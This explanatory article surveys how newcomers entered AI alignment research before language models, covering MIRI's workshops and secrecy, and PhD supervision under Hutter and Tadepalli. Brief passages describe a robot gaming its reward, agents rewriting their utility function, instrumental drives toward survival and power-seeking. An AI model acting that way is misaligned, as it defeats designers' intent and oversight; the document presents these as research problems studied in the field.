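# Academic entry routes into AI alignment research before the language-model era

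## What was alignment research before language models, and who could train a newcomer?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The first difficulty is giving instructions that capture that intent. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each scrap of dirt it picks up, the robot may empty its own bin and start again, because that earns more reward than a clean floor. This mistake does little harm in a floor cleaner, but alignment researchers are mostly concerned with future systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. A badly specified goal in such a system could do great harm, and switching the machine off might no longer be easy. People in the field often use the broader term "AI safety", which is also the category in most head counts.

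For most of its history, the field had no large language models to study. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, but most alignment research was on other subjects until about the end of 2021. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the safety of language models and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network) among the three largest categories of technical work in 2025. Someone who arrived in 2017 entered a much smaller field that studied different problems.

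### What the work consisted of

Researchers at that time wanted to make a kind of machine safe before anyone had built it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter admitted in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that "we can only guess at the technology, algorithms, and structure" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across a wide variety of tasks. Researchers were therefore limited to mathematical models of agents, small experiments, and philosophical argument.

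Agent foundations was the branch of alignment research furthest from actual machines. It used mathematics and philosophy to study what an ideal reasoning agent is and how to make one safe, and it was mainly the speciality of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. One problem was how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory requires that if A logically implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), and that every provable statement has probability 1. An agent that obeyed those rules could never be unsure of the 50th digit of π, since the digit follows from the definition of π. Any real reasoner is unsure until it has done the calculation, and needs a sensible way to bet in the meantime. Everitt and colleagues single out a model of this kind of uncertainty by Scott Garrabrant and others, partly because it avoids obstacles,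 related to Gödel's theorems, that arise when an agent reasons about an improved version of itself. This matters for safety because a machine that rewrites its own code needs grounds for trusting the result.

The experiments mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, usually in a game or simulation. Two examples come from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has led at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2016. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, describes a paper showing that programs for controlling simulated bodies could look robust under the usual tests and still fail badly against an opponent trained to exploit them. Another paper was based on the observation that people leave traces of what they want in their surroundings, so a program could infer some human preferences from a single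 snapshot of the world, without watching anyone act.

Much of the other work was philosophical argument. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) recounts how Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford worked out two claims that many researchers took as their starting point. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with quite different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Researchers could not test either claim on a superintelligent agent because none existed.

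A field in this condition is preparadigmatic, meaning it has no agreed methods, problems or standards for judging work. Researchers used different names for similar problems. Everitt and colleagues compared the main groups' research agendas and found that MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" covered roughly what DeepMind, the London AI company, treated as the problem of self-modification. They also found that what one MIRI paper called corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to be corrected or shut down) appeared in another MIRI document as "error-tolerant design". The literature was also young. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found a marked rise only from 2015, with most technical questions still open. A later review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), gives the same starting date for research on aligning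 AI with human values, and finds that the papers mostly propose new methods or ways to think about the problem.

This matters more for a beginner than for an established researcher. A physics student can work through textbook problems with known answers and find out the same day whether their method was right. A newcomer to alignment in 2016 had no such problems and could spend a year on a question that turned out to be confused. Bostrom told Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that besides brainpower he wanted to hire people willing and able to work where no clear method or paradigm existed yet. Hiring this way selects people who can manage without training, but it doesn't train them.

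### Where a newcomer could go

Few organisations offered work in alignment research, and most of the openings came late. MIRI was founded in 2000 under an earlier name. FHI followed in 2005 with three salaried researchers besides its director, and spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg, it hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. In 2014 these two organisations still made up almost the whole field. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their combined spending on AI safety that year at $1.75 million, and adds that FHI's share went mostly to broad strategic questions, with only limited technical work. In practice, anyone who wanted a technical post had one main employer to apply to, MIRI, whose research agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning.

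Funding grew after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded grants to academics at many universities, and by 2016, on the same estimate, more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme and together spent about $6.6 million. A student could now find a few professors, scattered across universities, who had both an interest in the subject and some funding for it. The Australian National University, where Everitt and Hutter worked, already had a group studying mathematical models of general intelligence. CHAI opened in 2016 and had roughly 25 PhD students by 2020. In 2018 FHI added scholarships for Oxford doctoral students and its Research Scholars Programme, a two-year salaried scheme for early-career researchers.

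Companies began hiring safety researchers at about the same time, but only a few. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them newly arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. Several of the companies' recruits came from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute, so at first industry hired people who had learned the work elsewhere. The company figures are based on conversations and hearsay about hiring, and an error of one or two people would change the proportions considerably.

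Counts for the whole field are even rougher. The model in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* implies about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2015. A commenter who was around at the time guessed at most 30, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high, because the model assumes each organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it was founded. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a PhD student, gives a more direct count for 2020. It found that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, the field's main technical discussion site, since late 2018, and that 37 of them worked on the subject full-time, as far as the student knew. The comparable figure for technical researchers in 2025 is about 600. Whichever early number is right, few people could have taught the work, and many of them were beginners themselves.

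The same student thought the field's real constraint was a shortage of teachers. Groups devoted to alignment lacked people who could guide and train juniors, the student argued, while universities had plenty of senior researchers. A commenter on the post, writing as Buck, replied that those senior researchers would not necessarily have anything useful to say about safety research, and that most students working in the area under academics had advisers without very smart thoughts on long-term alignment. Both were giving impressions, without data on how students had fared. They disagreed about how far general skill in AI research carries over to alignment, which the student had assumed it does to a fair degree.

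### What an apprenticeship would have to contain

Apprenticeship here means learning research by working with an experienced researcher who sets or shapes problems, demonstrates the work and gives frequent feedback. The usual argument for it is that research relies on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that researchers cannot fully put into words and that newcomers learn mainly through shared work.

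In *The Apprentice Experiment*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that many key research skills are "illegible". The teacher has practised them for so long that he or she no longer notices them, and so would never think to explain them. Wentworth argued that students learn these skills through exposure instead, by watching the teacher, trying the work themselves and getting feedback, ideally every day.

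Wentworth later made the idea more specific in *What Are You Tracking In Your Head?*, suggesting that experts keep a running estimate of something they cannot directly observe while they carry out a task. For instance, a theorist reading a proof may check each line against a simple example in their head, while a student watching sees only someone reading. Wentworth offered this as a hypothesis to explore and did little to defend it.

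The argument also compares two ways for an organisation to get people who each have many skills: searching for them and training them. Suppose one applicant in ten has any given skill, independently of the others. Finding someone with four particular skills then takes about 10,000 applicants, and each further skill multiplies that number by ten. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of skills, provided that learning one does not make another harder. Wentworth thought most schools and companies select far more than they train, which suits an established trade but works badly in a preparadigmatic field.

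Wentworth then tried this with an apprentice, Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. Aysajan had posted an open request for a mentor after struggling for lack of guidance. They deliberately practiced on problems outside alignment. Wentworth later commented that the practice loop never properly got going. Aysajan had been free to choose what to work on, and Wentworth now thought it would have been better to assign problems at first and let Aysajan choose later. Experience with other trainees had also persuaded Wentworth that about three people working full-time on the same problem in one room get much more done for the same amount of a mentor's attention.

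This is weak evidence for apprenticeship because there was only one pupil, no comparison, and no measure of success fixed in advance. It is better evidence of how an apprenticeship goes wrong. Some kinds of work may also need apprenticeship more than others. In *MATS Models*, a post drawing on a later mentoring programme, Wentworth conceded that ordinary education and careers already give experimentalists most of the skills they need. If so, tacit knowledge specific to alignment mattered more in agent foundations than in reinforcement-learning experiments.

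Five things follow that one can look for in any of the routes.

1. A problem of manageable size. Someone with experience has cut a question down until a beginner can get somewhere with it in weeks or months.
2. Frequent expert feedback. A person who knows the work looks at the newcomer's attempts often enough to catch a wrong turn before it has cost a term.
3. Sight of how an expert works. The newcomer watches the false starts and discarded ideas as well as the finished paper.
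4. A peer group. Others at a similar stage work on related problems close by.
5. An outside test of quality. People with no stake in the group, such as conference referees, judge the result.

The outside test is an addition to Wentworth's scheme, which relied on success being obvious when it came. It belongs on the list because a small group without agreed standards can easily keep approving its own work. Its drawback is that an outside judge can only apply the standards of an existing discipline, and alignment was not one in 2006. Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years, researchers felt strong pressure to produce papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

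Which of the five did PhD supervisors, CHAI and the Research Scholars Programme each provide, and did the nonprofit agent-foundations groups really lack them? A university could provide all five and still train people for a neighbouring subject, which is what Buck suspected. A nonprofit could work on the right subject but have nobody with the time to teach it.

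## How did the nonprofit agent-foundations groups bring in new researchers?

Before 2020, people who wanted to learn agent foundations outside a university mostly did so through MIRI. MIRI made the subject its main focus in 2013, after some years of trying to build communities concerned with existential risk. Over the next seven years it offered newcomers a reading guide, local study groups, research workshops, an annual summer programme, internships and, from 2018, short workshops for programmers. It ran many of the in-person events with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer reasoning and whose president sat on MIRI's board.

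### Learning from a distance

In November 2014 MIRI announced a research guide by Nate Soares, one of its researchers, to replace an older list of recommended courses (MIRI, 2014). *A Guide to MIRI's Research* begins with textbooks in set theory, logic and probability, then covers MIRI's open problems by topic.

One of these problems is to find the best action for an agent that is a subroutine in a program describing a small universe. The obvious method, comparing the consequences of each possible action, requires saying what would have happened if the agent had output a different action. It is unclear what that means, because the agent is fixed code that will only ever output one action. Soares told readers that nobody knew how to solve this problem even in principle, with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the universe.

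According to Soares, people generally joined MIRI in one of two ways. Some got to know the staff at a workshop, although workshops were infrequent and had few places. Others made progress on their own and then told MIRI about it. The fastest way for them to start was to find a problem people were working on in MIRI's online research forum and solve it. Soares admitted that the posts there could be opaque because researchers wrote them for colleagues who already knew the background. Learners could also fill in a form to ask for help or comments. MIRI made only light changes to the guide after 2015.

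MIRI encouraged people studying in their own cities to start or join local groups, called MIRIx groups. Demski's *Alignment Research Field Guide* gives advice that the MIRI team wrote with those groups in mind. MIRI seems never to have published how many groups there were or what their members went on to do.

### Workshops, summer fellows and interns

MIRI recruited some researchers through its in-person events. Its *Final fundraiser day* (2015) lists three new hires, two of whom had attended these events. Scott Garrabrant, who later led MIRI's agent-foundations research, had stood out at the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program and then kept posting new results on the forum. Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, had attended the earliest workshops and was lead author of a paper on how programs that can prove things about each other might cooperate. He later put off joining until 2016. The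 third, Andrew Critch, had co-founded CFAR.

MIRI had taken on two other researchers earlier that year, Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor. Three of the five recruits had finished or were about to finish a mathematics doctorate at the University of California, and the other two had master's degrees. MIRI had introduced some of them to alignment, but they had learned mathematics at universities.

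The summer programme ran every year from 2015 to at least 2019. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open* (2019) describes a retreat of just over two weeks that included an overview of CFAR's reasoning techniques, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety, and several days of research alongside MIRI staff. An earlier call, *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, also lists CFAR's techniques first among the four skills fellows would learn.

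MIRI's programme received over 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017 (MIRI 2018). Staff thought the 2018 programme got further into the technical problems than earlier ones and started more lasting collaborations. Participants ended the programme by writing up a batch of new analyses.

The internship was the longest of MIRI's regular programmes. In the summer of 2018, six interns spent ten weeks on research, much of it about "tiling", the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that made it safe. They also attended the summer programme and a joint workshop with interns from CHAI. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counts nine interns over the whole year, who stayed about two and a half months each and cost around $170,000 in total. MIRI wanted to hire three of them and had made offers to two. The review also lists another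 intern, Evan Hubinger, as co-author of a forthcoming paper with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators about trained systems that end up pursuing goals of their own. Hubinger later became a MIRI researcher.

MIRI used the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops to find engineers for a new line of research that involved building software. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of classes, discussion and walks at a house in Bodega Bay, California, with all travel paid. MIRI held eight of these workshops in 2018, with roughly 15 people at each, or over a hundred participants in total. One participant joined the staff full-time that year, four took internships, and about ten more looked likely to join within a year. Several others went to different safety organisations. MIRI also wanted the workshops to help people decide whether to enter the field.

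MIRI also used a grant from Open Philanthropy to fund three to six months of retraining for skilled people. It made two such awards in 2018, and one recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, another nonprofit.

### Research behind closed doors

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private unless staff decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit (Soares 2018, *2018 Update*).

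Soares gave several reasons for keeping research private. A better theory of how to aim an AI system at a goal might also help other people build more powerful systems, and it was hard to predict which ideas would do so. Researchers who worried about this tended to avoid whole areas of thought, but they reported thinking more freely when MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time, and Soares believed there might not be much left.

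In the same post, Soares acknowledged that MIRI would probably have more trouble attracting and judging new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people. Soares also expected MIRI to get less feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. Soares promised to make up for some of the damage to recruitment, largely through the workshops and internships, but expected most of the other drawbacks to remain. Anyone who wanted to work on what Soares considered the most exciting projects had to be in Berkeley.

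Keeping research private did the most harm to people trying to teach themselves. They could follow the advice to find an open problem and solve it only if they could see what the experts were working on. Agent-foundations researchers kept publishing, and their long introduction to the subject, "Embedded Agency", came out in 2018. But more of that year's research stayed private than Garrabrant had expected.

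Secrecy may have helped researchers already at MIRI, since they could discuss ideas with colleagues that they would never have put in a paper. Abram Demski, who worked there for years, came to doubt that secrecy was good even for the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that secret work lacks the feedback loops of public work and that this probably slows it considerably, though some at MIRI disagreed. Demski planned to hold more research calls in public, which would let outsiders watch the work.

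### How much of an apprenticeship was it?

Some beginners got problems of a manageable size. Garrabrant wrote a set of exercises on fixed points, a mathematical idea that recurs throughout agent foundations, and interns could work on questions close to the staff's own, though MIRI described the interns' projects as independent lines of research. People working from the guide had to narrow a problem themselves.

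Interns could get expert feedback for only ten weeks, and summer fellows for a couple of weeks at most. Afterwards they had to rely on forum comments and whatever contacts they had made. By comparison, PhD students in the United States typically have a supervisor for about five years, though the supervisor may not give them much attention.

Some newcomers could also watch experts work. Fellows in 2019 spent several days working on open questions with MIRI staff, and interns had a summer to see false starts as well as results. People outside Berkeley saw little of this, particularly after 2018.

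MIRI was best at giving new researchers peers. Few universities in 2018 could have gathered 30 people who wanted to work on alignment, but MIRI brought 30 fellows together for over two weeks. It also brought its interns together with CHAI's and gave people elsewhere a reason to form local groups.

This route was weakest on outside tests of quality. Soares complained that AI had no venue where researchers could report having become less confused about something, partly because such a result usually sounds obvious once stated. MIRI researchers won several awards in the AI Alignment Prize, but this was a competition within the field. In an unusually candid self-assessment, MIRI's Garrabrant predicted how much progress the group would make in 2018 and later scored its published results, which fell short of the prediction in three of five categories and matched it in the other two.

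The nonprofit route offered a few people each year four of the five parts of an apprenticeship, mostly in small amounts, and then stopped doing so. MIRI also used these programmes to decide whom to hire, so in Wentworth's terms they were as much a search for talent as a way of training it.

### The argument over breaking in

By about January 2022, most of these groups' ways of bringing in new researchers were gone. MIRI had held its last AIRCS workshops in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a LessWrong post from around January 2022, compares what was left with the machine-learning route into safety research.

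One writer could find no MIRI internships, apart from some that Hubinger was running separately. MIRI was also publishing less, which the writer supported as a precaution but which made it harder to contribute. In machine learning, a student could take good courses, earn a master's degree and a PhD with a scholarship, and submit papers for peer review. Someone who failed at safety research could still use the same skills to get a well-paid job. Agent foundations had no comparable path, and its skills had little value to other employers. The general training programmes were also mostly about machine learning, and their staff might not be able to judge work outside it.

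By one account, the most likely way in was to save enough to live on for three to twelve months and try to produce something impressive. Three months might be enough for someone who had already done much of the reading and some research, but getting a grant afterwards would take another month or two. Someone who failed would have little to show for it outside the field.

Wentworth agreed with the post's observations but thought it misplaced the cause. Wentworth argued that the field was preparadigmatic, so nobody knew which skills to teach, which concepts to use or how to tell good work from bad. MIRI had tried internships and workshops, but in Wentworth's view the yields "just weren't that great", at least for producing theorists. Any credential would probably be hollow, because most people doing this kind of research thought most of the others were going about it wrongly. Finding one's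 own way was also a central part of the job, and an easier route would not select people who could do it. Training people to do it might still be possible, but that would mean teaching them to create new paradigms, and Wentworth knew of nobody who had done that at scale.

The reply to this was that some of the hurdles test for something other than the ability to think well about a confused subject. Needing a year's savings favours people with money, and needing to be near Berkeley favours people who already live there. The reply also used the example of philosophy, where teachers face a similar lack of agreement and deal with it by having students read many competing views. Wentworth agreed that the problem was worth working on, but expected that attempts to copy the career paths of established fields would fail.

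Another commenter, who strongly favoured agent foundations, had proposed a similar path to people at MIRI, an apprenticeship system like a PhD, and reported "Not much interest". When asked why, the commenter could only guess at the reasons: a somewhat anti-academic culture, a belief that MIRI already had the smartest people, the time that teaching would take, or a lack of organisational energy. The commenter also wanted scholarships for young people and sabbaticals for established academics, some of whom already studied closely related mathematics under other names. This is one person's account of private conversations, and MIRI may have had better reasons than the commenter guessed.

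### The organisation or the subject?

Wentworth's evidence about yields is weaker than it looks. The AIRCS workshops were mainly for programmers, and Soares had advised mathematicians interested in agent foundations to choose the summer programme or an internship instead. Hiring also depends on the number of jobs, and MIRI (2018) was recruiting for agent foundations "at a much slower pace" than for engineering, so there might have been no job for a capable summer fellow. Above all, none of MIRI's regular programmes lasted longer than a summer, so their modest results are little evidence of what two or three years with a mentor would have done.

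MIRI had few people who could teach, with a core research team of only four in August 2015. Its leaders also thought that dangerous AI might arrive soon, which is a good reason to put a senior researcher's time into research instead of a student who will be ready in five years. This choice was reasonable given their view of the future, but they could have chosen differently. Money does not explain the choice, since MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and did not need to hold another fundraiser in those years after the one in 2019 (MIRI, 2024).

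Beginners' problems were hard to set, and their answers hard to judge, mostly because of the subject. Soares wrote in 2018 that researchers were still confused about how to name the alignment problem precisely, and a teacher in that position can't write a problem sheet with an answer key. The organisation was more responsible than the subject for how briefly newcomers worked with experts and how little outsiders could see. Longer placements would have required a few senior researchers to give up a good part of their week, but not a settled paradigm.

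MIRI began to scale back alignment research in late 2020, and its agent-foundations team left in June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. MIRI now campaigns for a global halt to frontier AI development. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) that Garrabrant, Demski and three others would continue the work at Resolution, another nonprofit, which plans to hire interns and junior researchers later.

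## How did individual PhD supervisors train alignment researchers?

A PhD offered far longer training than any of MIRI's programmes. But until CHAI opened in 2016, anyone who wanted to write a thesis on alignment or a closely related topic had to find a professor willing to supervise it.

### How a PhD works

A PhD is a research degree, and most computer science students receive a modest stipend during it. Applicants send a department their grades, references and a statement of their interests, and their chances are much better if a professor there wants to work with them. In the United States, students usually take courses for the first year or two and finish after five or six years. In Australia and much of Europe, they have normally done their coursework already, so they start with a particular supervisor and take three or four years. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*,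 Catt (2022) dates the research for one doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU) from July 2018 to April 2022.

Students and their supervisors worked mostly on papers. They chose a question small enough to answer in several months. The student did most of the work, and the supervisor commented on drafts and was often a co-author. They submitted the paper to a conference, where anonymous referees recommended accepting or rejecting it. After writing several papers, the student combined them into a thesis, which a committee of academics examined.

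A student whose stipend comes from a supervisor's research grant generally has to work on whatever the grant is for. A university scholarship or an outside fellowship leaves the student more choice of topic.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has published his terms for PhD students at two institutions. In *One PhD Student Position Available*, he advertised a place starting in 2003 at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland. He offered about 35,000 Swiss francs a year, no teaching duties, and travel money for students whose papers got into important conferences. He told applicants not to rule themselves out if they couldn't follow his papers, and suggested easier reading. His later page for the Australian National University, *Available Jobs and Student Projects*, mentions scholarships of around $30,000 a year plus a fee waiver. It warns that applicants from outside Australia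 would typically need a good publication already, or excellent results in a master's degree from a top university.

### Marcus Hutter's group

Hutter had his own theory, general reinforcement learning, for students to work on. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can see everything relevant about its situation and can recover from any mistake. These assumptions hold in many video games, which restart when the player loses, but a robot that drives off a cliff may not get another try. General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions and asks how an agent should act in a world it knows almost nothing about.

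Hutter's answer, called AIXI, is an ideal agent that considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes. It discards programs that contradict its experience and gives each of the others a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. This formalizes a preference for simple explanations, since a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over these weighted programs. No computer could do the full calculation, but the definition is exact enough to prove theorems about.

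It also gave students problems to work on. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) grouped unsolved problems under universal induction (learning general rules from data), the optimality of AIXI, its uniqueness, and the definition of intelligence. Hutter left out technical puzzles whose wider importance he doubted, and said which of the remaining problems he thought were hardest. MIRI's research guide also pointed readers to open problems, but Hutter's students could discuss his problems with him.

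Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was an early student of Hutter's at IDSIA. His *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) explains where each chapter came from. Hutter had proved that AIXI-like agents learn to behave optimally in certain environments and claimed that the result should extend to related ones, but had left the details open. Legg defined these classes of environment and worked out how they were related. Another chapter began as Hutter's handwritten, unpublished derivations, the kind of rough work that an expert would normally throw away. Legg checked the proofs, chose the most promising formula for a new learning rule, then programmed and tested it.

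Jan Leike's ANU thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), was partly an attack on Hutter's theory. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones, because however foolish a policy is, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour.

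AIXI's weights also depend on the programming language used to write the programs. With a bad choice, the agent may be almost certain that departing from some routine will lose it all future reward. It then sticks to the routine as long as this brings some reward, so it never finds out that it was wrong. In 2009 Hutter had called the theory a gold standard for work on intelligent algorithms, and Leike said these results dispelled that idea. Hutter nevertheless co-authored the paper that reported them. Leike also found that a definition in Hutter's 2005 book did not correctly maximise expected reward, and used a different one.

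The thesis ends with a problem from Hutter's 2009 list. When two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each assumes that some computer program generates its environment. But that environment includes the other agent, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so each agent has ruled out its actual environment from the start. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and Hutter thought a satisfactory solution should be worth a Nobel prize or Turing award.

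Hutter had posed the problem, and Leike solved it with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. Hutter was not a co-author of their paper. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It may answer at random when any definite answer would cause a contradiction. This let them define a large class of strategies that includes the ideal agent's own, so each agent can count the other's strategy among the possibilities it considers. Leike then proved that agents will eventually play close to their best responses to each other if they use Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent acts for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true.

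Tom Everitt, who overlapped with Leike at ANU, made safety his main subject. He worked with Hutter and two fellow students on agents that can rewrite their own utility function, the rule by which they score outcomes. If an agent judges the future by the rule it will have at that time, it has a reason to adopt one that gives every outcome the highest score. The danger goes away if the agent uses its present rule and correctly foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour, because it then expects the rewrite to lead to low-scoring outcomes. MIRI's interns were studying much the same question in 2018 under the name "tiling". In *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, Everitt (2019) classified the ways in which a reinforcement-learning agent's goals can differ from its designers' and suggested changes to prevent or reduce each problem.

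### What the acknowledgements show

General praise in thesis acknowledgements is poor evidence of good supervision, because almost everyone thanks their supervisor and people who leave a PhD early don't write acknowledgements. Legg and Leike were more specific. Legg was especially grateful that Hutter went through his work carefully and gave detailed feedback, and added that not every graduate student gets this. Eight years later, on another continent, Leike wrote that Hutter had spent countless hours reading his drafts and insisted on complete rigour in mathematical arguments.

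Hutter co-authored nine of the 15 papers listed in Leike's thesis. Four of the other six belong to a separate line of work, with a colleague in Germany, on whether computer programs eventually stop running. Hutter evidently didn't put his name on everything Leike wrote, so the nine joint papers probably reflect real collaboration.

Students also taught each other. Leike was an equal contributor with Everitt on one paper and with Mayank Daswani on another, and he helped to supervise the undergraduate thesis of Daniel Filan, who later worked on alignment at Berkeley. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists a 2017 paper by Everitt, Hutter, Jarryd Martin and one other researcher. Martin was among the fellow students Leike thanked. By 2017 beginners could also take a course at ANU that used Legg's thesis as a set text, according to ANU's *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence COMP4620/COMP8620*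 (2017). Few other places could offer newcomers lectures, assignments and an exam in a subject so close to agent foundations.

Much of the interest in alignment seems to have come from the students. None of the four headings in Hutter's 2009 list was about safety, and Legg discussed whether building intelligent machines was a good idea only in the last chapter, which was Legg's own work. Leike thanked four fellow students for encouragement to read more of LessWrong, and MIRI for making MIRIx workshops possible. Hutter trained students in the mathematics of ideal agents, which is only part of alignment. But he was willing to follow them into safety, and wrote papers on it with Everitt during and after Everitt's PhD.

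### Alex Turner at Oregon State

Alex Turner had to change supervisor to work on alignment. Turner started a computer science PhD at Oregon State University in 2016 and at first worked on computational chemistry. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner recalls deciding that being expelled would be better than missing an internship at CHAI in 2018. That decision gave Turner the courage to look for a new supervisor who would allow safety research, whatever happened to the funding. Prasad Tadepalli, who specialised in reinforcement learning and planning, agreed.

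Turner wanted to stop AI systems from causing damage that their designers had not thought to forbid. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalise it for that. Listing every such mistake in advance is hopeless. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), instead penalises the agent for changing what it would be able to do later. In its simplest form, the agent's reward for taking action a in situation s is

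R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the reward for the task, and Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still do at one of N other tasks after taking the action. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a machine would change the agent's prospects at many tasks, so the penalty would be large. The method produced cautious behaviour even when the other tasks were random and unrelated to what the designers wanted. Turner tested it first in small grid worlds and then in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. Turner also proves in the thesis that, under certain conditions, most goals give an ideal agent reason to seek power.

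Tadepalli co-authored the papers behind these chapters. Turner thanked him for "patient, knowledgeable advice" and for allowing research in new directions before it was clear that they made sense. Help with alignment itself came largely from others. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley also co-authored the first AUP paper, and in the thesis Turner thanked Rohin Shah of CHAI, Abram Demski of MIRI, and John Wentworth for ideas and support. Turner also studied textbooks alone, including ones on topology and functional analysis, and wrote up the lessons in a series of posts, which Turner later collected.

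The retrospective is mostly a list of mistakes. Turner had studied some subjects largely to catch up with admired researchers, written too defensively for fear of criticism, and deferred too much to high-status people. The most serious mistake may have been the choice of problems. In 2019 Filan suggested describing the whole alignment problem and how its parts fit together. Turner felt unready and went back to more clearly bounded work, because proving new theorems felt good. By 2022 Turner thought it would have been better to drop both impact measures (penalties such as AUP) and power-seeking much earlier. A commenter who had also moved on from impact measures agreed that they were not very useful for alignment, but defended the work on power-seeking.

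By this account, Turner recognised most of these mistakes only in 2021 or 2022, after three or four years. One trigger was a conversation with the researcher Quintin Pope about a new theory of alignment. Turner's enthusiasm for that theory may have made the earlier work look worse. Turner didn't blame Tadepalli for the mistakes, but an adviser from outside alignment would have had trouble telling Turner that a sound line of research wasn't producing anything useful.

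### Other universities and the first fellowships

Before 2022 several other students found supervisors in neighbouring fields. Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student of Percy Liang's at Stanford, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) with five others. The paper turned worries about advanced AI into problems that machine-learning researchers could test. David Krueger studied at Montreal under the deep-learning specialist Aaron Courville and worked with Leike, Everitt and Legg on a 2018 research agenda for training agents from human judgements. Parand Alizadeh Alamdari worked with Sheila McIlraith at Toronto on agents that consider their side effects on others. Michael Cohen published with Hutter at ANU before starting a doctorate at Oxford under the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. These cases show that a determined student could find a supervisor, but they don't show how many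 others tried and failed.

Outside money made it easier for supervisors to agree to alignment projects. Liang received one of the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of alignment research, chose seven PhD students for the first year of its AI Fellowship. One of them, Aditi Raghunathan, was working with Steinhardt and Liang on ways to guarantee that a classifier would resist small, malicious changes to its input.

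Some students combined support from several sources. Turner thanked Oregon State, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The last three are charitable funders or organisations focused on the long-term future or on doing the most good. Others did not need specialist grants. Leike had ordinary ANU scholarships, and wrote that they allowed "unrestricted" pursuit of academic interests. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded Legg's research, which Legg believed many funders would have refused to support at the time.

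### Two kinds of supervision

Hutter and Tadepalli supervised students in different ways. Hutter supervised work on a theory he had built, so he knew where it was incomplete and could judge both whether a proof was correct and whether it mattered to the theory. Tadepalli contributed his methods to a problem that the student had brought. Most supervision falls between these two approaches, as Everitt's move into safety shows.

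The difference was greatest at the start, when Legg could begin with Hutter's notes and an unproved claim. Turner had to find a problem and narrow it with help from people at other institutions. Hutter's students also got expert feedback on the subject of their theses. Turner got expert feedback on reinforcement learning and on how to turn an idea into a paper, but had to ask people elsewhere whether the idea would help with alignment.

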